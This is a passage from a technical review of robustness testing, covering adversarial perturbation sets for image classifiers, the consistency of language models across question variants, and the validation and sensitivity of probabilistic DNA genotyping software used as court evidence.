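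For each digit, their program found the closest training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to look more like that image, while staying within the ball. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new class for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

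They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 on these images. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its answer even when the change to the image had made that answer wrong.

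Training for robustness made this problem worse. Among the radius 0.3 images that human labellers said had changed class, an undefended network agreed with the labellers on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

Choosing a better radius cannot always solve the problem. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. A ball that covers the noise therefore also covers the pineapple image. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this, but finding one is as hard as solving the classification task, because it could be used to classify any new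 image perfectly by comparing it with one example of each class.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends choosing radii carefully. For digits, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* suggests that an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.1, a third of the usual benchmark radius, preserves the class. Bartoldson and colleagues checked attacked CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255 and found that the class is not always preserved, though the problem is smaller than for digits.

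### Robustness outside the set

Robustness under one norm often fails under another. For example, the first layer of the digit network built by Mądry and colleagues learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which removes small changes to every pixel but not large changes to a few. In 2017 Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen fooled the network with changes that were small in the ℓ1 norm. Training against several norms at once helps to a limited extent. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reported 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, up from 40.6% for earlier methods.

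Max Kaufmann, Daniel Kang and colleagues built a benchmark of attacks absent from a model's training, including 18 new ones outside the usual norm balls. They found that existing robustness scores did not capture performance on these attacks.

Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling ordinary disturbances. In a 2019 study by Dong Yin and colleagues, it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog alters. Conversely, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature can be fragile under adversarial changes but not under blur, noise or compression.

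The largest early comparison with natural changes is by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models that do better on the standard test usually also do better on new photographs, so the researchers measured effective robustness:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on the new data} - \text{accuracy predicted from the standard test}.$$

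Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on new photographs minus the accuracy predicted by a curve fitted to ordinary models. If a model scores 76% and the curve predicts 74%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

Robustness to artificial changes carried over little or not at all to newly collected photographs. Adversarial training clearly raised effective robustness to only one kind of natural change, the differences between neighbouring video frames. Taori and colleagues counted each model's worst result in each short run of similar frames. On two video collections, adversarially trained models beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But these models started from a lower accuracy, and those with the ResNet-50 architecture still ended up 8.5 and 0.7 points below their ordinary counterparts. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped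 across several natural shifts, but it sometimes failed. For example, one network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

More recent results are still mixed. In 2023 Lin Li and colleagues evaluated 706 robust models and found that accuracy under attack dropped sharply when the images came from a different source, although the models that were most robust on the original data tended to remain so on the new data. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares ways of training vision transformers and found that the methods ranked differently under artificial corruptions than under natural shifts. This evidence is weak because two of the three methods had only one trained network each.

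### Sets built from realistic changes

Researchers have also tried to define perturbation sets that are closer to real changes. Some of these sets still have simple formulas. A Wasserstein ball limits how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, so it can include a one-pixel shift without including every image. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which produces changes with a different structure from those in an ℓ∞ ball.

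A single number, the angle, describes a rotation. In 2017 Logan Engstrom and colleagues searched a grid of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels for combinations that fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy fell from about 93% to below 10%. A grid search can find failures but cannot prove there are none, because the network may fail at an angle between two grid points. A proof also needs a bound on how much the image changes between those points. Linyi Li and colleagues combined such bounds with randomised smoothing in 2020 and certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. This covers changes far outside any useful norm ball, but only rotations of the flat picture, not of the object itself, which would reveal surfaces missing from the original photograph.

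Simple lighting changes are easier to verify. If contrast is multiplied by $a$ and brightness shifted by $b$, each pixel $x_i$ becomes $ax_i + b$, which is linear in $a$ and $b$. A verifier can pass the ranges of $a$ and $b$ through the network with linear bounds, and split the ranges if the bounds are too loose. However, these two numbers cannot describe shadows and reflections, and the set is far less demanding than a norm ball. For a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.1 and random signs, brightening every pixel by 8/255 typically moves the margin by about 0.17, whereas the worst change in the ℓ∞ ball of that radius moves it by 9.6.

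In 2020 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter learned a perturbation set from examples, including photographs of the same scenes under different lighting. Their generator takes an image and a short code and produces an altered image. The set contains the outputs for all codes inside a norm ball, and adding random noise to the code gives a robustness certificate. The set can include shadows that no simple formula describes. However, the certificate covers only images in this set, and whether the set includes real lighting changes must be tested statistically on new photographs.

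Semantic edits, such as adding glasses to a face, have the same limitation. In 2020 Matthew Mirman and colleagues treated the generator and classifier as one network and certified its behaviour along lines between two of the generator's input codes. The user still has to trust that every image along the line keeps the same label. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi instead measured similarity by comparing a network's internal responses to two images. Training against changes that were small by this measure gave more than twice the next best model's accuracy against a combination of five unseen attacks. The result supports using learned similarity in training, but a proof based on it still faces the objection of Mangal and colleagues that an attacker can fool the network that judges similarity.

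### Consistency across variants of a question

Nobody has a formula for all the variants of a question put to a language model that should be equally easy. Kelly and colleagues therefore built each family in *Humanity's First Exam* from a single question, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the picture. A variant keeps the task but may have a different answer, so a model must ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones.

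As described earlier, the five best models' single-try scores of 96% to 98% dropped to an average of 85.8% when all sixteen answers in a family had to be right. The researchers calculated this stricter score from six tries per question, as the chance that four tries drawn from the six would all be correct for every question in the family. A model that is always right on three variants and right on five of six tries on the fourth has a single-try score of 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four tries from the six avoid the error, so its score for the family is 33%. Small gaps between models therefore widen on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

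The errors were concentrated in particular variants. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. Models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, and 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. Testing only one version of a question can therefore miss a weakness that many models share.

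Misread pictures caused about 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its stricter score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle and missed the altered detail, or accepted a false premise. Missing an altered detail resembles the failure that Tramèr and colleagues found in robust digit networks, which kept their answers after the correct answer had changed.

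Kelly and colleagues kept only variants that at least one of seven earlier models had answered wrongly, so these scores do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The scores also do not show that people are more reliable. On the original questions in the final set, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try across the whole set. The researchers did not test people on the variants or on repeated tries, so it is unknown how people would score under the stricter rule.

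## Testing evidentiary software on the most relevant cases

Abebe and colleagues point out that a program's overall accuracy does not guarantee its accuracy in a particular case. A laboratory may report that a program is right about 99% of DNA mixtures, but the errors may be concentrated in samples like the defendant's. Similarly, a gunshot detector may work well on a quiet street and badly amid traffic and fireworks. The researchers propose testing evidentiary statistical software, meaning software whose statistical output is evidence in court, on groups of cases that resemble the defendant's.

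*DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), similarly says it is inappropriate to apply a general statement about reliability to a specific case, because too many variables affect the result.

### How the software weighs a DNA mixture

Forensic laboratories examine about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats a different number of times in different people. Each version is an allele, and a person inherits one from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and produces a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly reflects the amount of DNA. More than two alleles at several loci suggest that the sample is a mixture. Some alleles may not appear when there is little DNA, and the copying also creates small false peaks.

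Probabilistic genotyping software uses these peaks to compute a likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H_1)}{\Pr(E \mid H_2)}.$$

Here $E$ is the evidence from the chart. For a two-person mixture, $H_1$ usually states that the suspect and one unknown person contributed, and $H_2$ that two unknown people did. A ratio above 1 supports $H_1$, and a ratio below 1 supports $H_2$. A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_2$. It does not mean the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1, and it gives no information about how or when the DNA was left.

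Suppose a sample from one person shows two alleles at a locus, with population frequencies of 10% and 5%, and the suspect has both. A random person has both with probability 2 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 1%, so the likelihood ratio is 100. Suppose instead that the sample is a two-person mixture showing these two alleles and two others. Two unknown people could divide the four alleles between them in six ways, so the evidence is less surprising under $H_2$. If we ignore peak heights, the ratio falls to 1/(12 × 0.10 × 0.05), or about 17. If the suspect's two alleles have much taller peaks than the others, one person probably contributed both, and the ratio rises again. The combined ratio is roughly the product of the ratios at each locus, so 20 loci with a ratio of 17 would give more than $10^{24}$.

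The analyst supplies several of the inputs, including the two hypotheses, the allele frequencies, settings for the laboratory's equipment and, in most programs, an estimate of the number of contributors. The two leading programs in the United States are STRmix and TrueAllele. STRmix's makers say that 91 American laboratories were using it by March 2025 and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*).

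Butler and colleagues list more than 20 factors that influence the result, such as the number of contributors, the amount of DNA from each, its condition, and how many alleles the contributors share. In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021) ran STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix on 428 mixtures with known contributors. The likelihood ratios for true contributors were well separated from those for other people when there was plenty of good-quality DNA and few contributors. Both sets of ratios moved towards 1 with less DNA or more contributors.

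DNA mixtures from family members are especially difficult to interpret because relatives share many alleles. *Probabilistic Genotyping of Single Cell Replicates from Mixtures Involving First-Degree Relatives* tested three kinds of three-person family mixture with standard methods. In all three, some relatives who had contributed no DNA received likelihood ratios between $10^5$ and $10^{13}$. A program can therefore have a low overall error rate and still produce very strong false evidence against a contributor's brother.

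### Why existing checks fall short

Defence lawyers have often asked to read a program's source code. Reading it can show whether the program implements its stated method, but Abebe and colleagues object that it gives no error rate. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) describes 18 faults in released genotyping programs, all found through testing or use. One fault, in EuroForMix, whose code anyone can read, gave a true contributor to a four-person mixture a likelihood ratio of about 0.02, although a person could pick out that contributor's alleles at one locus by eye. Buckleton and colleagues struggled to see the mistake even after being shown the right part of the code.

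Several of these researchers develop STRmix, so they have a stake in the question. Their list is also weak evidence against code review. Courts have overwhelmingly refused defendants access to the code, so reviewers have had few chances to find anything. FST, a program formerly used in New York, had a hidden function that sometimes dropped loci from the calculation. The researchers accept that a code review could have exposed it. Defence analysts discovered it by rerunning a validation sample and getting a different answer.

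Published validation studies measure error rates, but the developer has often helped to write them. Of eight validation studies of TrueAllele, seven had the chief executive of its maker as a co-author, and the eighth thanked him for his guidance. Independent studies would remove the conflict of interest, but their designers would still have to choose test samples without knowing the sample in the defendant's case. The EuroForMix fault, for example, mainly affected four-person mixtures, so even a large study of two-person mixtures could have missed it. In 13 four-person mixtures, correcting the fault changed the likelihood ratio by a factor of more than 1,000 for 9 of 52 true contributors and 718 of 3,198 comparisons with other people.

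The defence could also run the program itself if it can get access. Lack of access is one of the obstacles that *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) examines. Others had already proposed testing the program on inputs relevant to the case. Abebe and colleagues agree, but note that nobody had given lawyers a way to decide which inputs are relevant.

### A pass on every relevant group

Their method, robust adversarial testing, starts with a tool $A$ and a distribution $Q$ of test inputs, such as two-person mixtures of a certain kind. A function $\mathrm{check}(A, Q)$ returns "pass" if the tool performs acceptably on $Q$ and "fail" otherwise. The defence chooses this check and a distribution family $F$. The tool passes if

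$$\mathrm{check}(A, Q) = \text{Pass} \quad \text{for every } Q \in F.$$

If the check compares an error rate with a limit $\tau$, the requirement is $\max_{Q \in F} \mathrm{err}(A, Q) \le \tau$, which has the same form as a robust constraint. The multi-accuracy and multi-calibration conditions described earlier are special cases. The researchers considered reporting the worst error rate, but chose a pass-or-fail result because judges and juries must make a yes-or-no decision.

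In their example, the sample from the crime scene has two contributors and 100 to 200 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). One contributor probably left two to four times as much DNA as the other, and the laboratory used a particular manufacturer's equipment. The family contains three distributions, all of two-person mixtures:

- $Q_1$: mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA.
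- $Q_2$: mixtures analysed on that manufacturer's equipment.
- $Q_3$: mixtures with a contributor ratio between 2:1 and 4:1.

A tool that passes on all three groups may still fail on mixtures with all three features. Suppose each group contains 1,000 tests, and only ten tests belong to all three. If the tool fails on those ten and nowhere else, its error rate is 1% in every group, yet it is wrong on every test that matches the defendant's sample in all three respects. Abebe and colleagues therefore also allow groups of tests that match the sample on several features at once. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, so the number of groups can grow quickly while each group contains fewer tests.

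### From one sample to a set of tests

The defence first combines the test data from existing validation studies, as a practical substitute for an ideal database of every possible input with the correct answer. One public source is PROVEDIt, which supplied the 428 mixtures that Riman and colleagues used. Those mixtures contain DNA from only 22 people. The researchers compared each mixture with all its true contributors and with an equal number of people chosen at random from a separate population sample, which gave 1,257 comparisons of each kind.

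The defence then selects the tests that share chosen features with the defendant's sample. If the sample contains 100 picograms of DNA, one group might consist of all mixtures with 95 to 105 picograms. In a poster on the same project, Abebe and colleagues build a family of such groups around the case of Mayer Herskovic, a Hasidic man from Williamsburg in Brooklyn. His assault conviction relied heavily on genotyping software and was later overturned on appeal. One group consists of mixtures as degraded as if they had spent six days outdoors, and another of mixtures from Williamsburg's Hasidic community. Nobody had tested the program on such a genetically insular population.

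Analysts can only estimate some features of a crime-scene sample. In one New York validation study described by Jin and colleagues, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. If an analyst reports four contributors, the relevant test cases are therefore all the mixtures that the laboratory would judge to have four, including some that actually have five. Tests that give the program the true number, as in the study by Riman and colleagues, leave out this source of error.

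Finally, the defence chooses a performance measure and a threshold. For DNA the obvious measure is the false inclusion rate, the share of non-contributors whom the program wrongly links to the mixture. The poster suggests failing a tool if this rate exceeds 10%. Abebe and colleagues want the relevant research communities to publish what they consider acceptable, so that the standard can rise as methods improve. They think the defence has grounds to challenge the evidence if a task has no accepted measure.

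The definition of a false inclusion also needs a cut-off. One laboratory treats ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative. Under that rule, a non-contributor with a ratio of 500 is not a false inclusion, but would be one if the cut-off were 1.

A low false inclusion rate does not show that a program's reported ratios are the right size. If the ratios are correct, at most one non-contributor in a billion should get a ratio of a billion or more. According to a 2024 article that Butler and colleagues quote, checking this directly would take over a billion tests, although statistical shortcuts can reduce the number.

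### How many tests a pass needs

Suppose a program produces no false inclusions in $n$ independent tests. Its true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 error-free tests, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. If the defence matches tests to the case on more features and only 20 remain, the bound rises to about 14%, although the program has still made no mistakes. At least 29 error-free tests are needed to show that the rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

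Published studies contain groups of this size only when the groups are broad. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* reports no false inclusions among its four-person mixtures, and no false exclusions in 420 comparisons with true contributors. If the comparisons were independent, the upper bound on the false exclusion rate is 0.7%.

Test comparisons are often not independent. A laboratory can compare one mixture with hundreds of non-contributors, but if something about that mixture causes the program to err, many of those comparisons may fail together. The 3,198 comparisons in the EuroForMix example came from only 13 mixtures. If such a set produced no false inclusions, the formula would give a bound of 0.09% when counting comparisons, but 21% when counting mixtures. The right figure depends on how strongly errors cluster, so a report should state both numbers.

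Even a good program is more likely to fail if it must pass in every group. Suppose the limit is 1%, each group has 299 tests, and one false inclusion means failure. A program with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of passing any one group. If the groups share no tests, it has a 41% chance of passing three groups and about a 0.25% chance of passing 20. Larger groups solve this problem. With 913 tests per group, testers can allow four false inclusions per group and still enforce the 1% limit with 95% confidence. The same program then passes all 20 groups about 95% of the time.

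Adding groups does not make it easier for a bad program to pass. If its true error rate is above 1% in some group, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that group, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. A correction for the number of groups is necessary only if an expert quotes a separate bound for each group and wants 95% confidence that all the bounds hold. For 20 groups with 300 error-free tests each, the standard correction raises each bound from 1% to 2%.

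### Too many features, or the wrong ones

Abebe and colleagues specify that the check fails when a group is too small to estimate performance with confidence, so any tool will fail if the defence matches on enough features. If a third of the mixtures match on each feature, independently of the others, 428 mixtures shrink to 143, then 48, then 16. Abebe and colleagues recognise that an overly specific family would rule out all statistical software, and they leave how specific it should be to be decided in each case. They also argue that a lack of representative data may itself show that nobody has validated the tool sufficiently.

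That is a fair answer when a prosecutor claims that the software is reliable for this kind of sample, because the claim needs evidence. But a single "fail" can mean either that the program made errors on relevant tests, which is a reason to distrust it, or that it made none on too few tests, which is a reason to collect more data. A court should therefore see the number of tests and errors in each group as well as the pass or fail result.

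Butler and colleagues suggest that if a program does well on many samples that are harder than the defendant's, with more contributors, less DNA or more degradation, its success supports using it on the defendant's sample even when few tests match that sample closely. This requires knowing which samples are harder, and the number of contributors alone is not a reliable guide. In the MaSTR study, the program excluded some true contributors to three-person and five-person mixtures but none to four-person mixtures, which happened to have fewer missing alleles.

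The defence might also choose inputs on which the program is known to fail. Abebe and colleagues reply that the rules of evidence exclude irrelevant tests, and that the prosecution would challenge an unreasonable selection. The relevance rule is only a partial safeguard, because under the federal rules evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters in the case more or less probable. The rule would probably exclude tests on five-person mixtures from a case about a clear two-person sample, but it might not stop a lawyer from trying many plausible groups and presenting the one with the worst results.

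A lawyer who searches many small groups of tests can find one with a high error rate by chance alone. If a program has a true false inclusion rate of 1%, a group of 20 tests has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Among 20 separate groups of that size, the chance that at least one contains an error is 98%, and the lawyer could then report an error rate of 5% or more for that group. Setting the features, ranges and threshold before anyone sees the results would prevent this. It would also stop a prosecutor from widening a range to lower the error rate by including more tests.

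Some known failures are relevant, however. If the defence argues that the defendant's brother left the DNA, family mixtures are the right test, even though everyone expects the program to do badly on them. Excluding them for that reason would hide the weakness that matters most in that case.

Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not settle who is right when the two sides disagree about relevance, but they argue that trying to apply it would at least show where the difficulty lies. This would help modestly, because a judge can decide more easily whether 150 picograms is close enough to 100 than whether a program is "reliable". Federal courts already make some such decisions. Jin and colleagues describe two cases in which judges excluded genotyping results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had validated.

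### Use on real tools

No published study appears to have applied the full framework to a working forensic program. The 2022 poster listed the framework's technical feasibility as a question for future work. The closest follow-up is by Jin and colleagues, who include two members of the original team. They examined five reports in which American laboratories validated STRmix for their own use, and compared them with ASB 018, a national standard for such validation studies.

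All five reports could count as compliant under a permissive reading of the standard, but none provides what robust adversarial testing requires. The reports often set no explicit criteria for acceptable performance, and described the desired results in words such as "high" or "close". Maryland's laboratory found false inclusion rates of up to 1.3% and false exclusion rates of up to 16%, and concluded that the software had performed as expected. A defence lawyer with a 1% limit on false inclusions would have considered the 1.3% rate a failure. None of the laboratories used the errors it found to rule out particular types of sample.

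The tests also used few mixtures. To measure how well the program separates contributors from non-contributors, Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures and New York used 40. Even if there were no errors, and each mixture counted as one trial, the 95% upper confidence bounds on the error rate would be 16% and 7%. The five reports are a small sample, since about 90 American laboratories use STRmix and most have not published their reports.

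The reports also often omit details an outsider needs to sort the tests into groups, such as the range of mixture proportions or the exact ratios for non-contributors. Butler and colleagues recommend publishing these details for every test. Riman and colleagues did so for their 428 mixtures, so an expert could already apply a basic form of the framework to the versions of STRmix and EuroForMix they tested, without access to either program. The result would apply only to their settings and laboratory methods, and to cases where the analyst had counted the contributors correctly.

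## How far a likelihood ratio moves when its assumptions change

The tests in the last section vary the program's input. Analysts can also keep the DNA sample fixed and vary the assumptions behind the calculation, such as how common an allele is or how often the laboratory fails to detect one. If the likelihood ratio stays high under every reasonable assumption, its strength does not depend on which of them the expert chose.

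### The ceiling principle

American courts faced this problem before DNA mixtures were common. Laboratories in the early 1990s compared only three to five loci and estimated how rare a matching profile was by multiplying the frequencies of its alleles. The US National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992) describes a Manhattan murder investigation in which the estimates ranged from 1 in 500, obtained by counting matches in a database, to 1 in 739 billion, obtained by multiplying together lower bounds on the allele frequencies.

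Multiplying allele frequencies is valid only if the alleles are statistically independent. The Council used physical traits as an analogy. If one European in ten has blond hair, one in ten has blue eyes and one in ten has fair skin, more than one in a thousand probably has all three, because the traits tend to occur together. Alleles can also cluster within ethnic groups. Geneticists disagreed about how much this mattered, so the Council proposed a rule that would be safe in either case. For each allele, the analyst takes the highest frequency found in any of 15 to 20 populations, or 5% if that is higher, and multiplies these ceilings.

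If people mate at random within each group, the product of the ceilings is at least as large as the profile's frequency in every group, and so in any population made up of those groups. The 5% floor is a precaution for groups that nobody has sampled, where a rare allele may have become more common by chance. The Council recommended an interim rule, with a floor of 10%, for use until researchers had surveyed the populations.

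Suppose a profile has two different alleles at each of four loci, and every allele has a frequency of 5%. The ordinary calculation and the interim rule give

$$(2 \times 0.05 \times 0.05)^4 = \frac{1}{1.6\text{ billion}}, \qquad (2 \times 0.10 \times 0.10)^4 = \frac{1}{6.25\text{ million}}.$$

For a sample from one person, the likelihood ratio is the reciprocal of this probability. Doubling eight frequencies therefore divides the ratio by $2^8 = 256$.

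The rule uses a box uncertainty set, because each frequency takes its worst value independently of the others. It can therefore combine values that don't occur together in any real population. In a two-locus example from the Council, the profile's frequency is about 1 in 8,100 in the population where it is most common, but the ceilings give 1 in 3,000. The Council preferred the more cautious figure because it also covers people of mixed or unknown ancestry. Laboratories could compensate for the weaker evidence by testing more loci.

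The National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) dropped both versions of the rule. Nobody had carried out the planned survey, but other data had accumulated. Within a racial group, estimates from different regions or ancestries usually agreed to within a factor of ten, even between white Americans and Danes. Applying that margin to the four-locus example gives a likelihood ratio between 160 million and 16 billion, well above the interim rule's 6.25 million.

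The Council also accepted several criticisms of the rule. The 10% floor was arbitrary, and multiplying upper confidence limits does not produce a confidence limit for the product. The 1992 report had not specified which populations to include, so some experts and lawyers had concentrated on extreme examples, some of which had tiny databases or were irrelevant to the case. The Council still recommended a much smaller worst-case check. If nobody knows whether the perpetrator was black or white, the analyst can calculate the match probability from each database and use the higher.

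### One missing allele

Modern programs need assumptions about the laboratory as well as the population. One of these is the drop-out rate $d$, the probability that a copy of an allele in the sample fails to appear on the chart. Suppose a sample from one person shows only allele A at some locus, A has a frequency of 10%, and the suspect has A and B. If the suspect left the DNA, B dropped out and A did not, which has probability $d(1-d)$. If someone else left it, that person has either two copies of A, or one copy and another allele that dropped out. The likelihood ratio is therefore

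$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{d(1-d)}{0.01\,(1-d^2) + 0.18\,d(1-d)} = \frac{d}{0.01 + 0.19\,d}.$$

If drop-out is impossible, the ratio is 0 and the suspect is excluded. A drop-out rate of 1% gives 0.84, 10% gives 3.4 and 50% gives 4.8. The same chart can therefore be evidence for or against the suspect having contributed, depending only on the drop-out rate.

An older method avoids $d$ by using the proportion of people who have at least one copy of A. It approximates this proportion as twice the allele's frequency, or 20%, which gives a ratio of 5. The Council endorsed this method in 1992 as conservative, and it is for a suspect with two copies of A, because the full calculation then gives at least 10. For a suspect whose B allele is missing, however, 5 is the upper limit of the formula above, so the method favours the prosecution.

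Small changes at each locus also compound. An assumption that doubles the ratio at each of 20 loci multiplies the total by about a million. Abebe and colleagues cite work by Matthews and co-authors, who found that changing a program's parameters, such as one for genetic diversity in the population, can alter its ratios substantially. A common parameter of this kind, $\theta$, allows for the suspect and the true source having shared ancestry. For alleles with frequencies $p$ and $q$, the match probability at one locus is

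$$\frac{2\,[\theta + (1-\theta)p]\,[\theta + (1-\theta)q]}{(1+\theta)(1+2\theta)},$$

which is the familiar $2pq$ when $\theta = 0$. With all frequencies at 5%, raising $\theta$ from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers the four-locus ratio from about 450 million to 62 million. Over 20 loci it lowers the ratio by a factor of about 20,000, from roughly $10^{43}$ to $10^{39}$, which would not matter to any jury.

### Disagreements in court

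In the murder case against Oral Nicholas Hillary, two programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, gave different answers about scrapings from a 12-year-old victim's fingernails. *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (Catena, 2016), the judge's ruling on the evidence, reports that TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. The prosecution then asked John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, to analyse the same laboratory's data, and wanted to present his result at trial. The ruling gives no likelihood ratio from either program, but it describes how Buckleton chose the settings.

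The New York State Police laboratory had not validated STRmix for its own data, so Buckleton took some settings from other sources. One was the drop-in rate, which allows for stray alleles from contamination. He set it to zero because the laboratory had no figure, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. The prosecution still described his approach as the most conservative.

Perlin (2016), in *STRmix v. Buckleton*, blamed a different setting, the height below which peaks are discarded, which Buckleton had set at 50 units. Perlin developed TrueAllele, so he had a commercial interest in the dispute. He argued that some peaks between 30 and 50 units did not come from Hillary, and that STRmix would have excluded him at a threshold of 30, the value used in its published validation studies. He added that the main contributor had left about 250 times as much DNA as the other, while published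 tests had covered ratios only up to 25.

Judge Felix Catena found STRmix generally accepted as reliable, but excluded its result because the laboratory had not validated the software. He did not rule on which threshold was right. Catena acquitted Hillary in September 2016, according to *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) by Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele.

In a later drug case in California, both programs' results favoured the defendant. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports that STRmix calculated the evidence to be 24 times as probable if the defendant had not contributed DNA as if he had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. The choice of population changed TrueAllele's result by a factor of up to 14, and the choice of program changed the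 result by a factor of at least 50,000.

Suppose the other evidence had made the odds 1,000 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was in the sample. Bayes's theorem multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio. STRmix's result would lower them to about 42 to 1, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would make them 1,200 to 1 against.

Cybergenetics attributes the gap to the data that each program used. STRmix ignores peaks below a threshold, while TrueAllele models them all. By Cybergenetics' estimate, STRmix used only about 10% of the data, and its ratio also changes when the threshold does. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that the larger figure is better. Extra peaks help only if they contain more signal than noise and the program models them correctly. Thompson, who Cybergenetics says was hired by the prosecution, stressed that both results depended on contestable assumptions and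 called for validation on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

### Disagreements in controlled studies

Court cases may attract attention because the programs disagree, so they do not show how often programs disagree. Butler and colleagues summarise 20 studies that compared results for the same samples, including the four below.

| Comparison | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix and TrueAllele, 2024 | 48 mixtures, 152 comparisons | 52% within a factor of 100; 26% apart by 10,000 or more |
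| STRmix and EuroForMix, 2021 | 129 mixtures | 84% within a factor of 100, for true contributors without rare alleles |
| MaSTR and EuroForMix, 2022 | 27 mixtures | largest gap about $10^{12}$ |
| STRmix in three laboratories, 2024 | 265 profiles | over 92% within a factor of 10 |

How much a gap matters depends on the size of the two ratios. For one three-person mixture, MaSTR gave about $6 \times 10^{28}$ and EuroForMix $7 \times 10^{16}$. Both are overwhelming, so the factor of nearly a trillion between them would not affect a verdict. A much smaller gap can matter a great deal when the ratios are below 100.

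Greenspoon and co-authors compared STRmix with TrueAllele and found differences likely to change the conclusion about a contributor in 14 of 152 comparisons, or 9%. Many of the other large gaps involved likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000, which they treated as inconclusive. The worst disagreement came from a four-person mixture in which a minor contributor's DNA was degraded. TrueAllele's ratio was below one in ten million, while STRmix's was above one million. The researchers traced the gap mainly to how the programs handle missing alleles and stutter, the small false peaks that copying DNA creates beside real ones.

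Programs with similar models can also disagree. In a 2014 study, three programs that use only the presence or absence of alleles analysed a faint profile under hypotheses involving three people and produced likelihood ratios of about 2 billion, 950 million and 10,000.

In the three-laboratory study, the laboratories used the same version of STRmix with identical input files and settings, so the assumptions did not change. The differences between their results came from the program's random simulation, which gives a slightly different answer on each run. The study is good evidence that STRmix usually repeats its own results closely, but it does not show that different assumptions would give similar results.

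NIST's draft review concluded in 2021 that there was too little public data for an independent assessment of reliability. The final version, from December 2024, still criticises the lack of data but adds that more data would not be enough to measure reliability. Experts base likelihood ratios on models and judgements, so no sample has a single true ratio against which to check a program. Tests on mixtures with known contributors can show whether the ratios support the correct hypothesis and whether they are about the right size on average.

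### Reporting a range

If a likelihood ratio has no true value, an expert can at least show how much it depends on the assumptions. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that Bayesian theory describes how people should use their own likelihood ratios but does not require a juror to adopt an expert's. A juror may reject assumptions that the expert accepts.

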